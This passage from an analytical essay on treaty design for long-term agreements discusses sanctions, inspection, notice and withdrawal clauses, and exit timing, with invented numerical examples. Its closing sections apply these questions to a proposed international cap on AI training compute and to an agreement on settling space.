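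Sanctions could instead end when the offending leader leaves office, as in McGillivray and Smith's model. The agreement should also require the new government to recall any ships still within reach, because otherwise the leader could hand power to an ally and the country would keep its gains. The offer to lift sanctions would have little effect on a state that no longer feared them.

### Reducing the damage

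Inspection and notice periods give the other parties time to respond. In the earlier war example, B would lose 100 from a breach without warning and 5 from fighting now, so it tolerates a 5 per cent chance of a hostile successor. If A has to give notice before leaving, and inspectors can check its shipyards in the meantime, B can prepare ships of its own. If this halves B's loss to 50, the tolerable chance becomes

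$$\frac{5}{50} = 10\%$$

With a 2 per cent risk at each change of government, B can now wait through five changes instead of two. Other measures add to the effect. Suppose that ratification by rival parties halves the risk at each change, and that a deposit in escrow deters half of the hostile governments that still come to power:

| Measures in force | Risk per change | B's loss from a breach | Chance B tolerates | Changes B will wait through |
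|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 100 | 5% | 2 |
| Notice and inspection | 2% | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| The same, plus ratification by rivals | 1% | 50 | 10% | 10 |
| The same, plus escrow | 0.5% | 50 | 10% | 21 |

If governments change every eight years, B's patience grows from 16 years to 168. These figures are invented. The measures might also overlap, since the governments that escrow deters could be the same ones that ratification would have kept out. A risk of 0.5 per cent is still about sixty times higher than the level at which an agreement among ten signatories would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years.

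A hostile government might not give notice. If one in five hostile governments would launch secretly and escape the inspectors, B's expected loss from a hostile government is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 100 = 60. B then tolerates only an 8.3 per cent chance of a hostile government, which allows four changes of government in the second row of the table.

Inspectors can catch large violations without examining everything. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers a factory making AI chips with tamper-proof controls. If inspectors test one finished chip in a thousand, they have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised chips, and a chance of over 99 per cent for a batch of 5,000. Starships would be easier to see than chips, but sampling helps much less when a single hidden shipyard is enough to breach the agreement.

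A successor can expel the inspectors, although doing so warns the other side. After North Korea expelled its inspectors, other governments had almost four years before its first bomb test, but they didn't prevent it. If A becomes far stronger, B may be unable to respond effectively even with a warning. B's loss fell to 50 only because it could build ships in time. If it cannot match A's engines, the loss returns to 100 and the tolerable chance to 5 per cent.

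#### When one party leaves

The damage also depends on what the remaining parties do. Finke contrasts the Washington Naval Treaty, which ended for all members once one gave notice, with the Paris climate agreement, which continues for the rest when one leaves.

If nine signatories of a settlement ban stay bound by it after the tenth leaves, they avoid a race among themselves, but the tenth can claim other star systems while they stay at home. It might leave for that reason. A rule that releases everyone once one state leaves would deter such a state by threatening it with nine competitors, but the election of one hostile government could then destroy the whole agreement. A compromise would be to keep the nine bound to one another while allowing them to match whatever the tenth builds, though each would then own ships that one of its own later governments could misuse. If the tenth is too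 strong for anyone to match, neither of these last two rules protects the others.

### Whether to allow an exit

Most treaties allow states to leave. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found withdrawal clauses in 70 per cent of her sample. Escape clauses, which let a member set aside some obligations for a time, appeared in 19 per cent, and some treaties had both. Only 13 agreements, about 6 per cent, had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date. She argues that the details of these clauses stop members from abusing them, for example by requiring a notice period before withdrawal or approval before using an escape clause.

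States may also refuse to join an agreement they can never leave, but they do not always prefer the easiest exit. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) examines 619 agreements and finds that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods, though few agreements have them. Governments seem to value protection against a partner's sudden departure as well as their own freedom to leave. They also preferred types of clause they had signed before, so habit may partly explain their choices.

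Democracies have a special reason to want a way out of agreements, since they don't know what their next government will want. *Never Let Me Go* (Huikuri and Shim, 2024) examined 2,536 treaties that protect foreign investors. A democracy whose companies invest abroad wants to bind the host government, but the same terms bind its own successors. The study found that democracies accepted longer commitments with less democratic hosts and kept more flexibility with more democratic ones. Investing autocracies showed no such pattern. If the same reasoning applied to a long reflection, a democracy would agree to bind its successors mainly when it distrusted the other side.

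The case against an exit clause is that it lets a hostile successor leave lawfully, with less damage to its reputation. Huikuri and Shim cite research showing that democracies leave international organisations more often than other states do. In their view, exit clauses matter because they control when a departure takes effect and because leaving unlawfully harms the state that does it. They do not claim that treaties with easy exits end more often.

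When a withdrawal takes effect can decide whether it matters. In June 2017 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris agreement. Members could not give notice in the agreement's first three years, and a withdrawal took effect a year after notice, so the United States left on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. President Biden rejoined, and the country was out for only 107 days. When Trump returned to office in 2025, only the one-year notice still applied, and the United States was out again in January 2026, with three years of his term remaining.

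The Gambia also gave notice to leave the International Criminal Court, but its president lost an election a few weeks later and his successor revoked the notice. A notice period would have to last at least a full term of office to guarantee an election before every exit. It would then work much like the rule that two successive governments must agree to repeal, but wouldn't require a constitutional amendment. A movement that won twice could still leave, and a government with ships ready might not wait for the notice period to end.

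Koremenos distinguishes notice periods from waiting periods, during which no member may leave. According to Helfer's summary of her findings, treaties more often have long notice periods when members are tempted to cheat while others comply, and long waiting periods when the treaty addresses a commitment problem. A long reflection would face both problems. Some investment treaties keep protecting existing investments for ten to twenty years after a state leaves. A similar clause could forbid launches for twenty years after withdrawal, but it would restrain only a government that still cared about the law or feared the other signatories.

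This evidence is mostly about what states choose to sign, so it has the same selection problem as the compliance rates for alliances and doesn't show that a longer notice period would make a particular treaty last.

### Finke's proposal for limiting AI

Finke's paper of July 2026 applies these questions to an agreement that would cap the computing power used to train an AI. He assumes that China and the members of NATO sign it and that some weaker states stay outside. His survey of earlier agreements found no treaty that specifies when it has achieved its purpose and can end. They mainly deal with states that want to leave before then, and their terms vary widely:

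| Agreement | When a member may leave | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | After about 14 years, for any reason | 2 years |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | If extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests | 6 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | The same | 3 months |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | The same, but not during an armed conflict | 12 months |
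| Paris Agreement | After 3 years, for any reason | 1 year |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer | After 4 years, for any reason | 1 year |

Finke wants the conditions for relaxing the cap to reflect the actual risk, but also to be verifiable by states, leave them enough sovereignty and have a precedent. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it may arrive while AI is still dangerous. Companies could also spend the last years before that date preparing to expand as soon as it passes.

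Finke therefore recommends a cap that starts immediately and lasts five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The signatories would have to approve the conditions. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke bases the plan on the 1985 ozone convention, which committed its members to research and left binding limits to a protocol two years later. He reverses the order because AI develops too fast to delay the limits.

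A member could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Finke bases the notice period on a case in which an outsider obtains enough chips to train an AI at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice when the work began could still stay ahead of the outsider. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau (2010) analysed in *Exit, No Exit*. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

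The reasoning is sound for a threat from outside, but the agreement would be less protected against a member state's new government that opposed it. Four months is too short for most countries to hold an election, and the government that wants to leave would probably judge for itself whether events were extraordinary. It could also block every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. Finke suggests that moving to the next phase might require approval from only some signatories, which would prevent a single government from blocking it. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty as a reason to omit an exit clause where possible, but that treaty had one and is better evidence for requiring a long waiting period before withdrawal.

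The same method would probably give a much longer notice period for settling space. If the fastest outsider needed ten years to build a starship, signatories could accept almost ten years' notice and still respond in time. Several elections might take place before an exit took effect. If a breakthrough let one state build a ship in six months, that notice period would be dangerously long for the others, so they would need a way to shorten it quickly.

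None of these measures would be dependable if one state became so strong that the others could neither punish it nor catch up. That is the main argument for more drastic proposals, such as irreversible changes to a state's own AI or jointly controlled AI enforcers, perhaps running on chips with the shared security controls that Aarne and Petrie describe. But these proposals would protect the promise by taking the decision away from later governments.
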